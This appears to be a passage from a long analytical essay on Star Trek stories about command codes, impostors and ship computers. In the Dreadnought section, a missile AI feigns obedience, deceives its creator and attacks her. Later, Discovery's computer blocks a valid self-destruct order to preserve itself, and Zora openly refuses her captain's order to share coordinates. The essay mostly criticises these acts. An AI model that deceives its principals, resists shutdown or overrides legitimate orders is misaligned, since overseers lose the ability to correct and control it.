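Torres beams aboard the missile. *Dreadnought*, a long recap Jim Wright wrote from memory after a viewing or two, describes it greeting her and asking about her health. She explains the error and persuades it to stop and cancel the target. She returns to Voyager, where the officers discuss using the missile for spare parts. Then it sets off for Rakosa again.

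The missile has pretended to obey, as Riker did with the Ferengi in "Rascals". Torres protests that she never taught it to lie, and it corrects her, pointing out that she prepared it for 37 kinds of security breach. According to TrekToday's *Retro Review*, one was that she herself might be compromised or go soft.

1. Torres has told it that it is in the Delta Quadrant.
2. The odds of that are negligible, so the information must be false.
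3. Torres wants the mission to succeed, so she wouldn't give it false information willingly.
4. Therefore the Cardassians have captured her and are forcing her to do it.
5. Her order to stop is really the enemy's order, so it should carry on.

Each step is sensible if the one before it is true. The missile's error is in step 2, where it treats something very unlikely as impossible.

### Why the truth doesn't help

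Torres is telling the truth, and everything she could add would fit the missile's theory equally well.

| What Torres can truthfully say | How it fits the theory that she is a captive |
|---|---|
| I am B'Elanna Torres | The Cardassians would send the real one |
| You are in the Delta Quadrant | This is the false information they gave her |
| The planet ahead isn't your target | They would say this to save the target |
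| Nobody is forcing me | They would make her say so |
| I serve on a Federation ship now | The Federation has a treaty with the Cardassians |

Suppose the missile puts the chance that it is in the Delta Quadrant at 1 in 1,000,000 and the chance that the Cardassians have captured Torres at 1 in 100. If it is in the Delta Quadrant, she will certainly say so. If she is a captive, her captors could have her tell many different stories, and the chance that they choose this one might be 1 in 1,000. The chance that she is a captive telling this story is then 1 in 100,000, so the missile should consider capture ten times as likely as the story being true.

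Torres can't improve those odds by repeating herself, since a captive would do the same. She needs evidence that her captors couldn't produce, and the positions of the stars would be the natural choice. If the chance that the Cardassians could fake a whole sky is 1 in 100,000, checking the stars would turn odds of ten to one against her into ten thousand to one in her favour. But according to TrekCore's *Dreadnought Synopsis*, the missile believes that Torres was coerced into logging false data. Once it suspects its own records as well as Torres, no evidence is left that could change its mind.

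Even at odds of ten to one against Torres, the missile should have stopped. A 1 in 11 chance that she is right, with two million lives at stake, means about 180,000 expected deaths. If the missile stops and she is a captive, a Cardassian base survives until the next attack. Torres built a weapon that attacks unless someone proves that it shouldn't, the reverse of a permissive action link.

Torres had a reason to design it that way, since the Cardassians might have captured her and forced her to call off the missile. Her safeguard against going soft is harder to defend. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until the ship has passed the Sirens, because he knows his judgment will fail for a short time. Torres's order has no end date, and it overrides her later judgment, which is better than her judgment when she gave it.

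### Torres against her own program

When Torres beams back to the missile, her access codes no longer work. Wright compares what follows with Kirk's habit of talking computers to death. Torres reminds the missile of the hypothetical games they used to play and asks it to assume that she is telling the truth. It agrees, and when she asks what could then explain such a large navigational error, it suggests damaged or missing files.

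This is a clever way around the missile's distrust of her, since it can follow an argument without trusting the person making it. Torres gets a list of its files and notices an old Cardassian one. But the missile treats her argument only as a hypothetical and never accepts that she may be right. It reconsiders her position, decides that as a member of a Federation crew she is on the Cardassians' side, classes her as a spy and shuts off her air.

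Kirk could turn the M-5's own beliefs against it, but Torres finds no way to do the same to the missile. While she works on a way to board it again, the officer Harry Kim encourages her by pointing out that the missile never second-guesses itself. He means that she should worry less, but this lack of self-doubt is also what is wrong with the missile.

After failing to persuade the missile's computer, Torres tries to sabotage it. She starts the original Cardassian program, which competes with her own program for control until hers deletes it as a virus. With little air left, she fires a phaser through the shielding of the missile's engine core while the computer tries to bargain with her in her own voice. Voyager beams her out just before the explosion. Janeway, who had evacuated most of the crew and was about to blow up Voyager in the missile's path on her own authority, cancels the countdown.

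### Lending the codes to a hologram

In "Cathexis" (1995), the crew faces the same question, because Janeway's officers can't tell which orders come from their own colleagues. Tuvok, the security chief, and Chakotay, the first officer, return by shuttle after an attack near a dark nebula. Chakotay's body is alive but his mind is gone. Tuvok recommends going into the nebula after the attackers. On the way, the pilot, Tom Paris, changes course and Torres shuts down the engines, and neither remembers doing it.

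Jim Wright's *Cathexis* recounts how the ship's holographic doctor solves this by scanning the victims' brains. He finds that a second set of memories was present at the time of each act. Something without a body is moving from person to person. No test of voice, handprint or code would catch it, since it has the victim's body and may have the victim's memories.

Janeway lends her command codes to the Doctor, who has no brain for the intruder to possess. Reactor describes him as a backstop in case Janeway is compromised, rather than the person in charge. Memory Alpha adds that he may countermand any of her orders that he can attribute to the intruder.

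This is the best arrangement in any of these stories. The Doctor isn't vulnerable to the threat everyone else faces, so his agreement is worth more than a second human officer's, and he has a medical test to back up his judgment. Janeway keeps command, so a mistaken Doctor can obstruct her but has no reason to run the ship.

This safeguard works only while the Doctor is running. Someone soon disables his program and locks it so that the crew can't restart it for hours. The codes automatically revert to Janeway, which is the situation she had judged unsafe. The intruder doesn't have to corrupt the Doctor or steal anything from him. Tuvok is the most likely culprit, since he had just visited sickbay on a vague errand about sensors and learned there that the Doctor had evidence of an assault.

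When the Doctor was offline, command reverted to Janeway. This let her respond to an attack, but it also meant the computer might obey an impostor who had possessed her. The computer could have prevented that by refusing all but routine orders until the Doctor was running again, but this would have left her unable to defend the ship even if she was not possessed.

### Why splitting the codes fails

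Janeway next decides to divide the codes between herself and Tuvok, reasoning that the intruder can't occupy two people at once. TrekCore confirms that the loan came first, then the Doctor's shutdown, then the split.

Her theory is correct, but there are two intruders. One is Chakotay's mind, which has been moving from person to person to keep the ship out of the nebula. The other is one of the Komar, beings that live in the nebula and feed on neural energy. It has possessed Tuvok since the shuttle attack and wants to bring the crew into the nebula as food, and Janeway is about to give it half of her authority.

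Splitting the codes between Janeway and Tuvok is bad whichever way the split works. If either of them can use the codes alone, Tuvok can take the ship into the nebula. If both must agree, he can't do that by himself, but he can stop Janeway from leaving.

Suppose two officers each have an independent 1 in 10 chance of being under alien control. If either can act alone, the chance that an intruder can use the codes is 19 percent, up from 10 percent with a single officer. If both must agree, that chance falls to 1 percent, but there is a 19 percent chance that an intruder can block a genuine order. Neither arrangement prevents both problems if one of the officers is already an impostor.

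Chakotay prevents the announcement by possessing Janeway and making her hit Tuvok. The crew thinks an alien is attacking the security chief, so Paris stuns her. Chakotay is the only intruder on the crew's side, but he cannot prove who he is, and the crew treats him as the enemy for most of the episode.

Janeway eventually suspects Tuvok because the intruder keeps attacking him. The M0vie Blog (2014) finds this a weak basis for accusing him and suggests a better one, that the trouble began when Tuvok returned and that he would benefit from the split. The timing is useful evidence, but the benefit is weaker, because anyone Janeway picked would have gained from it. The strongest evidence is that Tuvok was the only witness to the supposed attack by a ship, proposed the pursuit, and was alone with the nurse, Kes, when she fell unconscious from what turned out to be a Vulcan nerve pinch.

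Torres then discovers that someone deliberately erased the shuttle's logs, and Janeway notices that the trail Tuvok has been following lacks the traces a ship's engines would leave. Tuvok draws a phaser and steers into the nebula himself, so the codes hardly matter any more.

Chakotay takes over Torres's body and ejects the ship's engine core, which Torres has no authority to do. When Janeway asks who authorized it, the computer answers "Commander Chakotay". The computer goes by the authorization used, which this time identifies the right person, whereas a check of the body at the console would have identified Torres. Janeway realizes that the intruder is her first officer, disables Tuvok with an energy pulse that drives out the Komar, and uses a map that Chakotay left in sickbay to find the way out.

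### Tuvok gives up his clearance

In "Meld" (1996), Tuvok realizes he is unfit for duty before anyone relieves him. He has joined minds with the murderer Lon Suder to understand why Suder killed a crewman, and some of the man's violence stays with him. When Janeway asks how he is, he admits that he is unsettled but says it shouldn't affect his work. According to ReviewBoy's *Meld*, he later locks himself in his quarters, deletes his security clearances and declares himself unfit. Memory Alpha lists the code he uses in the episode as Tuvok-1-4-9-4-Lambda.

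A computer can accept an officer's order to remove his own access with little proof. The order removes a dangerous officer's access if Tuvok is right about himself, and if he is wrong, the ship does without a healthy security chief until someone restores his permissions. An impostor could use the same order to lock out a rightful officer, so there has to be a way to restore permissions. Someone other than Tuvok should have to do it, because otherwise he could undo his own precaution when his judgment got worse.

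Deleting Tuvok's clearance only limits what the computer will do for him. He later wakes in sickbay, gets past the force field around his bed and goes to the brig. There he knocks out the guard, releases the force field on Suder's cell and tries to kill Suder with another mind meld. Suder argues with him, and Tuvok can't go through with it. Tuvok had given up his authority, but he still had his strength and training, and the guard evidently wasn't ready for an attack by the head of security.

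Few people in these stories could have reported themselves as Tuvok did. Data didn't know he was being controlled, and in "Cathexis" neither Paris nor Torres remembered being possessed. Self-reporting helps only when the person can notice the problem, and even Tuvok misjudged himself the first time Janeway asked.

### A familiar face

Two impostors avoid the computer's checks by deceiving people who can already pass them. One is Thomas Riker in "Defiant" (1994), a duplicate of William Riker created by a transporter accident years earlier. He comes to Deep Space 9 posing as William. Kira shows him the warship Defiant and unlocks its controls, and he steals it for the Maquis. Memory Alpha records her code in the episode as Kira-Delta-5-4-7-Alpha.

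The computer works correctly here, since Kira is who she claims to be and has permission to unlock the ship. Checking the visitor's body would not have helped either, because Thomas has William's voice, DNA and palm prints. Only a question about William's life since the accident would have told them apart, and people rarely question a decorated officer that way on a friendly visit.

In "Renaissance Man" (2001), kidnappers hold Janeway and demand Voyager's engine core. The Doctor takes on her appearance and voice, returns to the ship and gives orders as the captain, and her officers comply because they believe he is Janeway. In "Cathexis" Janeway had trusted him with her codes because nothing could possess him, but kidnappers can blackmail him because he cares about her. By this episode he also has his own code, which Memory Alpha lists as ECH-Omega-4-2. ECH stands for Emergency Command Hologram,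 a version of the Doctor that can command the ship.

### Who is refused and who is obeyed

The table sorts the six stories by their errors, whether the mistake is a machine's or a person's.

| Story | Refused | Obeyed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Civil Defense" | Sisko's crew, then Dukat | Rules left by absent Cardassians | False refusal |
| "Dreadnought" | Torres | Torres's own earlier instructions | False refusal |
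| "Cathexis" | Chakotay, acting through others | The Komar in Tuvok | Both |
| "Meld" | Tuvok, at his own request | Nobody wrongly | Neither |
| "Defiant" | Nobody | Thomas Riker | False acceptance |
| "Renaissance Man" | Nobody at first | The Doctor as Janeway | False acceptance |

Making a given check stricter reduces false acceptances and increases false refusals. Suppose a ship's officers give 200 orders a day, or 73,000 a year, and impostors make ten attempts a year. A loose voice check refuses 0.5 percent of the officers' orders and accepts 2 percent of the impostors' attempts. A strict one refuses 5 percent of the officers' orders and accepts 0.1 percent of the impostors' attempts. In an average year, the loose check wrongly refuses 365 orders and accepts 0.2 impostor attempts, while the strict check wrongly refuses 3,650 orders and accepts 0.01 impostor attempts.

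The strict check is therefore worth having only if obeying one impostor is worse than refusing about 17,000 genuine orders. That is clearly false for an order to play music. It could be true for an order to hand over the ship, unless a wrongful refusal can also lose the ship, as it nearly does on Deep Space 9. The right setting depends on the order, so using one setting for all orders will be wrong for most of them.

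A better check, such as the Doctor's brain scan, reduces both errors but takes time and equipment. When that isn't practical, the computer's strictness should depend on what the order would do if an impostor gave it. Orders to cancel an attack or give up a clearance usually need only an easy check, because someone can reverse them later. Orders to fire or to lock everyone else out should require a harder check.

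Stopping isn't always the safe choice, though. Chakotay delays the crew by a few hours when he shuts down Voyager's engines outside the nebula, but when he ejects the engine core inside it, the ship has only its thrusters to escape the Komar, who are already attacking.

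## 1990 to 2023: the Borg and control of Starfleet's computers

Checks on voices, palm prints and codes protect a ship only if the officer who passes them is still on its side. The Borg, who first appear in 1989, are a collective of part-machine humanoids whose minds work as one over a network. They grow by assimilation, which means capturing people, putting machinery into their bodies and adding their knowledge to the collective. An assimilated officer still has the voice, palm prints and code needed to pass the checks, and every other Borg now knows the code too.

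### Fighting a captain who knows the plan

In "The Best of Both Worlds", a two-part story from 1990, the Borg abduct Picard and turn him into Locutus, their spokesman. Riker takes command of the Enterprise-D and fires a weapon his engineers have improvised from the ship's main deflector dish, but it has no effect. According to Memory Alpha, Locutus explains that Picard's knowledge has prepared the Borg for anything Riker might try.

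Admiral Hanson gathers forty ships to stop the Borg near Earth. Elizabeth Shelby, an officer who specializes in the Borg, warns him that they are ready for whatever Starfleet has planned. Hanson replies that Picard would never help the Borg. He is right about Picard's loyalty, but the Borg don't need Picard's cooperation, and they destroy the fleet within minutes.

Riker does better because he assumes that the Borg know everything Picard knew. Before the battle he changes the scrambling on the ship's communications. He also uses a plan that Shelby had already explained to Picard, splitting the ship into its saucer and rear section. The Borg ignore the saucer, as Picard would have, because the rear section carries the main weapons. The saucer then fires a spread of antimatter, which hides a shuttle carrying Data and Worf. They coast through the Borg ship's protective field with the engines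 off, beam aboard and bring Locutus back.

A defender who knows that a secret has been stolen can still use it, because he knows what the enemy expects. This probably works only once, though. Riker's new communications setting is less clever, because an enemy with Picard's memories might well guess its name, "Riker-One".

### Why a minor command was enough

Riker wants to block the signals that join Locutus, now aboard, to the collective. Data advises against it, because Borg who lose key components destroy themselves and cutting the link might kill Picard. Instead, Data connects his own brain to Picard's implants. By then the Borg ship is 27 minutes from Earth, and the Enterprise is 42 minutes behind it.

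Data gets through on his third attempt. Riker tells him to disarm the Borg's weapons, but Data can't get past the collective's protection of its weapons and power systems. Riker is about to ram the Borg ship when Picard manages to say "Sleep". Dr. Crusher thinks he is exhausted. Data realizes that Picard means the commands for regeneration, the Borg's equivalent of rest, which are less secure, as DeCandido's *Star Trek* recap also notes. Data orders all the Borg on the ship to regenerate, and the attack stops.

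This works for three reasons.

1. Data doesn't have to break into the network, because Picard is a genuine member of it. Crusher compares cutting him off to asking a person to sever an arm, so the Borg can't simply revoke his access.
2. The Borg protect each function according to its purpose. Regeneration is routine, so they guard it lightly, but a drone that is asleep can't fire a weapon.
3. Regeneration also affects the systems that the Borg do protect. The sleeping ship runs on minimal power and loses its protective field, and the power network then overloads and blows the ship up.

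A better design would protect each command according to the worst thing it could cause. In 2013, thieves reached the payment systems of the retailer Target with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, an account nobody had thought of as a route to customers' card numbers. The Borg could also have limited how many drones regenerate at once, which would have stopped Data without anyone having to notice that he wasn't Borg.

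The writer, Michael Piller, had no ending until two days before filming was due to start, when he decided to make the Borg's interdependence their weakness. The idea that the Borg protect their weapons commands better than their sleep command may therefore have been added late for convenience, but the reasoning is sound, and Starfleet later builds the same weakness into its own fleet.

### The only key to the Enterprise-E

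Picard is back in command within days. Six years later, in *First Contact* (1996), Starfleet trusts him less. When the Borg attack again, it orders him to keep the Enterprise-E away because his history with them makes him "an unstable element". He disobeys and joins the battle. Because he can still hear the collective, he knows where the fleet should fire, and it destroys the Borg ship.

A smaller Borg vessel escapes into the past to prevent humanity's first faster-than-light flight, and the Enterprise follows it. Some of the Borg beam aboard unnoticed. Picard works out that they plan to take over the ship, and its systems then begin rerouting to the engine room, according to TrekCore. He orders Data to lock the main computer, which Data does with an encryption code.

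Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the key can use it. Picard needs a new key because the Borg are assimilating his engineers and gaining their codes. Unlike the lockout in "Brothers", this one doesn't shut out the captain, since Picard can still start the self-destruct sequence from the bridge with two other officers.

The Borg cannot break the encryption, so they have to take the ship deck by deck, and they capture more than half of it. They send drones onto the hull to build a beacon on the deflector dish and call for reinforcements. Picard, Worf and the helmsman go out after them and release the dish by hand, and Worf destroys it. The Borg now need the ship's weapons to stop the flight, and they need Data's key to use them.

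### The Queen works on Data

The Borg capture Data in a fight outside the engine room. He tells them that they can't get at the codes stored in his brain, and they answer that they only have to find his weakness. Assimilating a human officer would have given them the codes along with everything else he knew, but Data is an android, so they need him to hand the codes over.

Engineers call an attack on the person who holds a key "rubber-hose cryptanalysis", after the idea of beating the key out of them. The Borg start by drilling into Data's head, according to DeCandido's *Star Trek* recap. The Borg Queen, who leads the collective, then appeals to his long-standing wish to be more human. She turns on the chip that gives him emotions and grafts living skin onto him so that he can feel pleasure. When he tries to escape, a drone cuts the new skin and he feels pain.

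Picard comes to the engine room and offers himself in exchange for Data. The Queen lets Data go, but he says he doesn't want to leave. Data cancels the self-destruct sequence, enters the encryption codes and aims the ship's torpedoes at the first faster-than-light craft, but they miss. He then breaks open a coolant tank, and the gas dissolves the Queen's flesh. The other Borg aboard die with her.

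In "Rascals", Riker unlocks almost nothing when he pretends to give in to the Ferengi. In *First Contact*, Data apparently gives the Borg Queen real access to the computer, since the torpedoes do launch, and he keeps control of the attack only by aiming them himself. If she had given that job to a drone, humanity would have lost its first warp flight, with no self-destruct countdown left to stop her. The deception works because she wants Picard to watch his friend fire the torpedoes.

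By this point the ship's only defence is Data's integrity. Most of the crew has left in escape pods, and Picard is a prisoner. Nobody can tell whether Data is lying to the Queen or has joined her, though Picard thinks he has joined her. Data later admits that her offer tempted him for 0.68 seconds, which is a long time for an android.

Data passes the test, but one success is weak evidence that relying on a single keyholder is safe. In "Brothers", which aired two weeks after the end of "The Best of Both Worlds", a signal from Data's maker made him hijack the ship without his knowledge. Picard could have had Data erase his copy of the key, which would have made the Queen's efforts pointless but might have locked the crew out for good. He could also have had Data split the key with an officer who then left for Earth in an escape pod. The Queen would have needed both of them, but losing either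 one would have locked the crew out of the computer.

### What the Borg left in Picard

The third season of *Star Trek: Picard* (2023), set in 2401, shows that Starfleet had good reason to worry about Picard, though not the reason it gave. Dinh's *RECAP*, the official website's summary of the episode "Võx", describes an attack that began with his capture.

1. While Picard was Locutus, the Borg wrote new genetic code into him that let his body receive their signals. Crusher removed the implants, but nobody could detect the code.
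2. Changelings, aliens who can take any shape, steal Picard's original body from a research institute. By now he lives in an artificial one. Their leader is Vadic, who also seizes the starship Titan for a time.
3. Changelings posing as Starfleet officers add part of his altered DNA to the software of the transporters. The software treats it as biology common to every species.
4. Anyone who uses a transporter receives the DNA. In humans it takes hold only up to the age of 25.
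5. Picard's son, Jack Crusher, has inherited the alteration in a form that sends signals instead of receiving them. He can control other people's actions, and the Queen draws him to her.

Picard learns what Jack is before the Queen gets him and posts two armed guards at his door, but Jack takes control of both and leaves in a shuttle. The guards are vulnerable to the same attack they are meant to prevent. In "Cathexis", Janeway gave her command codes to a hologram because her crew could be taken over.

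### Every ship at once

Starfleet has meanwhile gathered its fleet at Earth for Frontier Day, which marks 250 years since its first Enterprise set out. Shelby, now an admiral, demonstrates Fleet Formation, which lets the ships move and fight as one. According to Memory Alpha's *Fleet formation mode*, Starfleet's central computer then controls the ships automatically, and their crews can't override it. A former researcher on the series counted 339 ships in the formation.

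Picard is astonished that Shelby, of all people, would endorse something so like the Borg. In 1990 she led the team that boarded the sleeping Borg ship and saw how a single command could disable a perfectly connected enemy.

The Queen then sends Jack's signal through a beacon on her ship. The younger officers throughout the fleet turn on their superiors and take the bridges, and the linked ships open fire on the space station that guards Earth. In *The Fleet in PIC*, a study of the ships on screen, Hillebrand and Schneider count Shelby as the first to die. Picard had tried to warn her by radio, but the connection failed before he could finish.

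Starfleet's decision to link its ships is easier to defend than it looks. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of capturing any one ship, and that linking the ships prevents this but creates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attacker captures the link. Starfleet should then expect to lose about 3.4 of its 339 ships without the link and about 0.34 with it. But the linked fleet loses either every ship or none, and if it loses every ship, nobody is left to win them back.

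Captain Shaw of the Titan abandons his bridge and dies getting Picard and his old officers to a repair shuttle, which isn't connected to the new systems. La Forge takes them to a museum, where he has spent twenty years restoring the Enterprise-D. The ship is so old that it was never connected to the link.

Versions of this plot were common by 2023. TrekCore lists two other recent *Star Trek* stories in which someone turns Starfleet's own ships against it. *Chekhov's Frontier Day begins in Picard Season 3 Episode 9* (ComicsXF, 2023) compares the plot to the 2004 series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which an old warship survives a surprise attack because its commander refused to network its computers.

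*Picard* had used a fleet takeover with the opposite moral the year before, in its second season. A Borg Queen seizes a fleet through the Stargazer, and Picard orders the self-destruct. She turns out to need the ships to prevent a disaster, according to *Must It Always Have Galactic Import* (2022), and the clue was that she had only stunned the bridge officers. As with the Bynars, her purpose was good but nobody had agreed to her methods. Picard couldn't have known her purpose in time, and an attacker could also have stunned the officers.

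### A cybersecurity researcher's reading

Richard Forno (2023), who teaches computer science at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, draws four main lessons from the season in *Somehow, 'Star Trek: Picard' is one of the best depictions of the state of cybersecurity*, an essay published in *Fortune* that May. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society hosts a copy titled *How 'Star Trek: Picard' informs us about cybersecurity*.

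Forno's first lesson is that attackers can compromise a supply chain by hiding malicious code in a product or an update, where it arouses no suspicion until they activate it. This fits the transporters well. Starfleet might have caught the change by comparing the software with an older copy, or by asking why a library of DNA common to all species contained a sequence from one man. The comparison breaks down after the discovery, because replacing bad software usually fixes the machine, but correcting a transporter doesn't cure the people who have already used it.

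Forno's second lesson is about insiders, and his example is Jack Teixeira, an airman whose arrest for leaking American military secrets was then in the news. This lesson fits less well, because Teixeira chose to share the documents, while the young officers neither chose their part in the takeover nor knew about it. Forno does allow for insiders co-opted by someone else, but the officers, like Data in "Brothers", had no motive for anyone to detect.

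The third comes from Fleet Formation, which he treats as a well-intentioned safeguard that the enemy hijacked. He advises organizations to consider the risks carefully before adopting centrally administered systems. This is too generous to Starfleet's planners. According to Memory Alpha, Changeling infiltrators had influenced how Starfleet built the system, so some of the people weighing its risks may have been working for the enemy. A more careful review by the same officials might still have approved it.

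The *Fortune* version puts this passage under the heading "Humans remain the weakest link". One ship in the episode is a good counterexample, because its automation defeats a crew that has already beaten the hijackers. Captain Benbassat of the Excelsior reports that his crew has retaken the bridge from the assimilated officers. The link between the ships still controls the Excelsior, pulls it out of formation and lines it up in front of the others, which destroy it.

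The last lesson is to keep a backup that attackers can't reach, like the Enterprise-D. Forno suggests that governments could fall back on the fediverse, a group of independently run social networks, if Twitter became unreliable. The general advice is good, but the comparison is poor because the fediverse is online and the Enterprise-D is useful because it is offline. Starfleet was also lucky to have a backup, since it hadn't planned one. La Forge was restoring the ship as a surprise for his friends.

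### A network and the people in it

The Enterprise-D is an odd refuge because people stole it so often between 1988 and 1993. Being offline did not stop Data or the Bynars, who were aboard. In 2401 it protects the ship from the link, while the crew is safe because Picard's old officers are all well over 25. A *Star Trek* review at Jammer's Reviews separates these two routes of attack, through the link and through the crew, and the fates of individual ships show that either one is enough.

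| Ship | In the link? | Who holds the bridge | Who controls the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, at first | Yes | Assimilated officers | The Borg |
| Excelsior, after its crew fights back | Yes | Loyal officers | The Borg |
| Intrepid and Trumbull | Apparently not | Assimilated officers | The Borg |
| Titan, while cloaked | No | Loyal officers | Its crew |
| Enterprise-D | No | Loyal officers | Its crew |

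The entries for the Intrepid and the Trumbull are the least certain, because they depend on fans' close study of the footage. If the fans are right, cutting the link would not have saved the fleet, because officers with valid access were flying those two ships by hand for the Borg.

In the last episode, Seven of Nine, the Titan's first officer and a former Borg, retakes the bridge with phasers that beam their targets into a locked room instead of stunning them. She then cloaks the ship, which cuts it off from the Borg network because the link needs a direct line of sight. The Titan attacks the rest of the fleet to buy Earth some time. Assimilated crew members whom Seven had not secured sabotage the cloak, according to TrekMovie's *Star Trek* review.

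Neither Seven nor Picard can defeat the fleet ship by ship. Riker and Worf search the Borg vessel for the beacon that, according to Bell of Lost Souls, transmits the signal controlling the fleet, while Picard goes to free his son. The Enterprise-D destroys the beacon, and the young officers recover. As in 1990, the defenders win by finding a single point on which the rest depends, but here they disable Starfleet's own ships.

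Starfleet could have limited the damage by letting each crew leave the formation. A hijacker could also use that exit to refuse remote orders, the same problem that *The Wrath of Khan* raised with its prefix codes. But if a captain and first officer can together take their ship out of the link, a hijacker who controls both of them gains one ship, whereas a hijacker who controls a link nobody can leave gains 339. An exit would not have helped ships whose young officers held the bridge, but Benbassat had retaken his bridge and needed only a way to disconnect.

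## 2019 to 2026: ship's computers that can refuse

At Frontier Day, the fleet's computers obey whoever controls the link between the ships. The computer in *Star Trek: Discovery* (2017–2024) instead learns to refuse orders, including its captain's. The change begins in 2257, when the USS Discovery meets an alien Sphere and takes aboard its archive of 100,000 years of data, which merges with the ship's systems.

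### Discovery won't blow up

In "Such Sweet Sorrow" (2019), Christopher Pike, Discovery's temporary captain, and his first officer, Saru, order the ship to destroy itself. They want to keep its archive of Sphere data from Control, an artificial intelligence that threatens all life in the galaxy. According to Reactor's *Today rocks!* (2019), the data stops the auto-destruct. The Enterprise then tries to destroy Discovery from outside, but the empty ship raises its own shields.

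The order is valid. Pike and Saru are who they say they are, they have the authority to give it, each has agreed separately, and they have an excellent reason. Nobody has hijacked the computer, as Data did in "Brothers" when he locked Picard out and it refused Picard's orders. The archive is protecting itself.

The officers can't destroy the ship, so they send it 930 years into the future, where Control can't reach the archive. Most of the main characters go with it. DeCandido, who wrote the Reactor recap, thinks any viewer could have guessed a week earlier that the destruction would fail, since the Sphere had already gone to great lengths to survive. He adds that a series named *Discovery*, with a third season on the way, was unlikely to destroy its title ship. The refusal is thus partly explained by the series' need to keep the ship, though it also follows from what the archive had done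 before.

### The archive and the hijacker

In the third season the same behaviour helps the crew. Osyraa, leader of a criminal power called the Emerald Chain, captures Discovery in an episode from December 2020. Her boarders take engineering and then the bridge (*To Be Free, Face Your Deepest Fear*, 2020), and she is fully in command by the start of the next episode (TrekMovie, *There Is A Tide…*, 2020).

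Her people try to delete the Sphere data. According to Memory Beta, a fan encyclopedia that also covers the licensed novels and games, the data moves into the ship's small robots, which help the officer Sylvia Tilly fight back. In the season's last episode, Michael Burnham, the former mutineer from "Battle at the Binary Stars", resets the primary and secondary computer systems with the code Burnham-Gamma-6-0-2-Epsilon-Echo.

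The archive's motive may not have changed since 2019, although the audience is meant to cheer for the robots. It resists Osyraa, who wants to delete it for a bad reason, just as it resisted Pike, who had a good reason for wanting to destroy it. Protecting itself puts it on the right side here only because the hijacker is the one attacking it. If Osyraa had left the data alone and just wanted to fly the ship somewhere, the archive might not have taken sides.

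Between its arrival in the future and the hijacking, the computer also begins to seem friendlier. It speaks in a new voice and suggests ways for Saru to help his exhausted crew, including a film night. Den of Geek's *Star Trek* article traces the computer's self-awareness to the merger with the Sphere data, and cites as evidence that the ship defended itself while empty.

### The crew in Zora's hands

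By the fourth season the computer has emotions and calls herself Zora, a name she chose because it means "dawn" or "new day" in some cultures. Burnham is now captain. The crew faces a huge gravitational anomaly that destroys worlds and jumps from place to place without warning, and they learn that someone made it.

According to the broadcast captions in the University of Auckland's library record *Stormy Weather*, the ship follows the anomaly's trail into a void where Zora's outside sensors go dead. She becomes acutely aware of a heat lamp, a faulty food machine and a tiny temperature error in the shuttle bay, and can't push them into the background. Gray, a young civilian, calms her with a board game, and she recovers enough focus to notice something odd on the hull. She hesitates to report it because she can't identify the cause, but Gray tells her to report it anyway. When the hull breaks,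 Zora has to seal the section with a man named Cortez still inside, and he dies.

The crew then proposes sending a signal through the void for Zora to follow out. Before anyone has worked out how, Zora tells Burnham that she can't do it because she is afraid and blames herself for Cortez. This is also a refusal of a kind, and Burnham treats her as she would a frightened officer. She tells Zora about hiding in a cabinet at the age of ten while attackers took her parents, and about blaming herself for years afterward. Zora promises to follow a signal if the crew can give her one, and they soon find a frequency that works.

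Leaving the void will make the ship too hot to survive in, so everyone except Burnham is stored in the transporter's memory. Burnham stays on the bridge in a protective suit and tells Zora to bring the crew back when it is safe. Once the heat overcomes Burnham, nobody is left to overrule the computer. Zora gets the ship out and restores everybody.

### Refusing the captain openly

In the next episode, "...But to Connect" (2021), Zora locates the makers of the anomaly, whom the crew calls Species Ten-C, outside the galaxy. According to the captions in the University of Auckland's *But to Connect*, Burnham asks for the coordinates, and Zora replies that she has decided to keep them to herself because the crew would probably go there and be in great danger. Burnham says the decision belongs to the captain and her superiors, and orders Zora to share the coordinates. Zora apologizes and says,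 "I will not."

Zora says what she is withholding and why, so Burnham can argue with her, whereas the missile in "Dreadnought" pretended to obey Torres and then set off again.

Zora's reasoning is still weak. Delegates from across the galaxy are meeting to choose between contacting Species Ten-C peacefully and using a new weapon on the anomaly. Only the peaceful plan needs the coordinates. The weapon's inventor, Ruon Tarka, proposes that Discovery jump inside the anomaly to deliver it. By withholding the coordinates to protect her crew, Zora makes it more likely that the delegates will send the crew into a different danger. She also considers only the people aboard, whose care is her stated purpose, although Tarka warns the delegates that billions could die.

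When an officer refuses an order, another can usually take over the task, but nobody can do this calculation without Zora. Stamets, the scientist in charge of the search, has already asked about borrowing a newer Voyager's computer, but only Discovery has the Sphere's data.

### What Stamets is afraid of

Starfleet sends Dr. Kovich, a senior official, to assess Zora. Regulations forbid putting a fully sentient artificial intelligence in control of a ship's systems, and if he finds her a risk, he has the authority to move her mind into another body. When Burnham objects that it is her ship, Kovich replies that it belongs to Starfleet.

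Britt, in *Star Trek canon just radically changed one huge starship AI rule*, thinks the ban almost certainly goes back to the M-5, which attacked Starfleet's own ships. That is plausible, though Kovich doesn't explain the rule, and everyone is thinking about Control. Britt also points out that nobody set out to make Zora, unlike the M-5, which Daystrom designed.

Stamets objects that Zora has become sentient, has unlimited access to every system on the ship, and lets emotion override her normal functions. He warns that she could open an airlock in anger or fire torpedoes in fear, and the crew could not stop her. His colleagues answer that Control never had emotions and that Zora has shown only good intentions, but Stamets thinks her emotions make the risk worse.

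He would rather not say any of this in front of Zora, so he calls for loud music and a group hug, which would let him whisper. The crew can't hold a private meeting about the ship's computer inside the ship. Kovich cancels the music because he wants full transparency. That is fair to Zora, but it also means she hears every doubt and knows what would settle it.

During the evaluation, Zora says her primary function is to care for the crew. Kovich points out that no ship's computer has that as its core programming and asks who gave it to her. The purpose is kind, but she gave it to herself, which ought to worry Stamets more than the coordinates do, because she could presumably replace it with another.

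### The shutdown device

Zora offers a compromise before anyone demands one. She has built a device that will erase her mind if her behavior becomes threatening. The crew confirms that it would remove her completely, and Stamets is relieved.

Gray and Adira, a young officer, are appalled. Gray lives in an artificial body and doesn't see why Zora's unfamiliar form should count against her. Another objection is that Stamets trusts everyone else aboard, though any of them could find a way to destroy the ship. He replies that he knows his colleagues and their values, and that Starfleet can discipline them if they break the rules. He says the device gives the crew the same hold over Zora. But the device would kill her, and nobody would execute Tilly for refusing to hand over a file.

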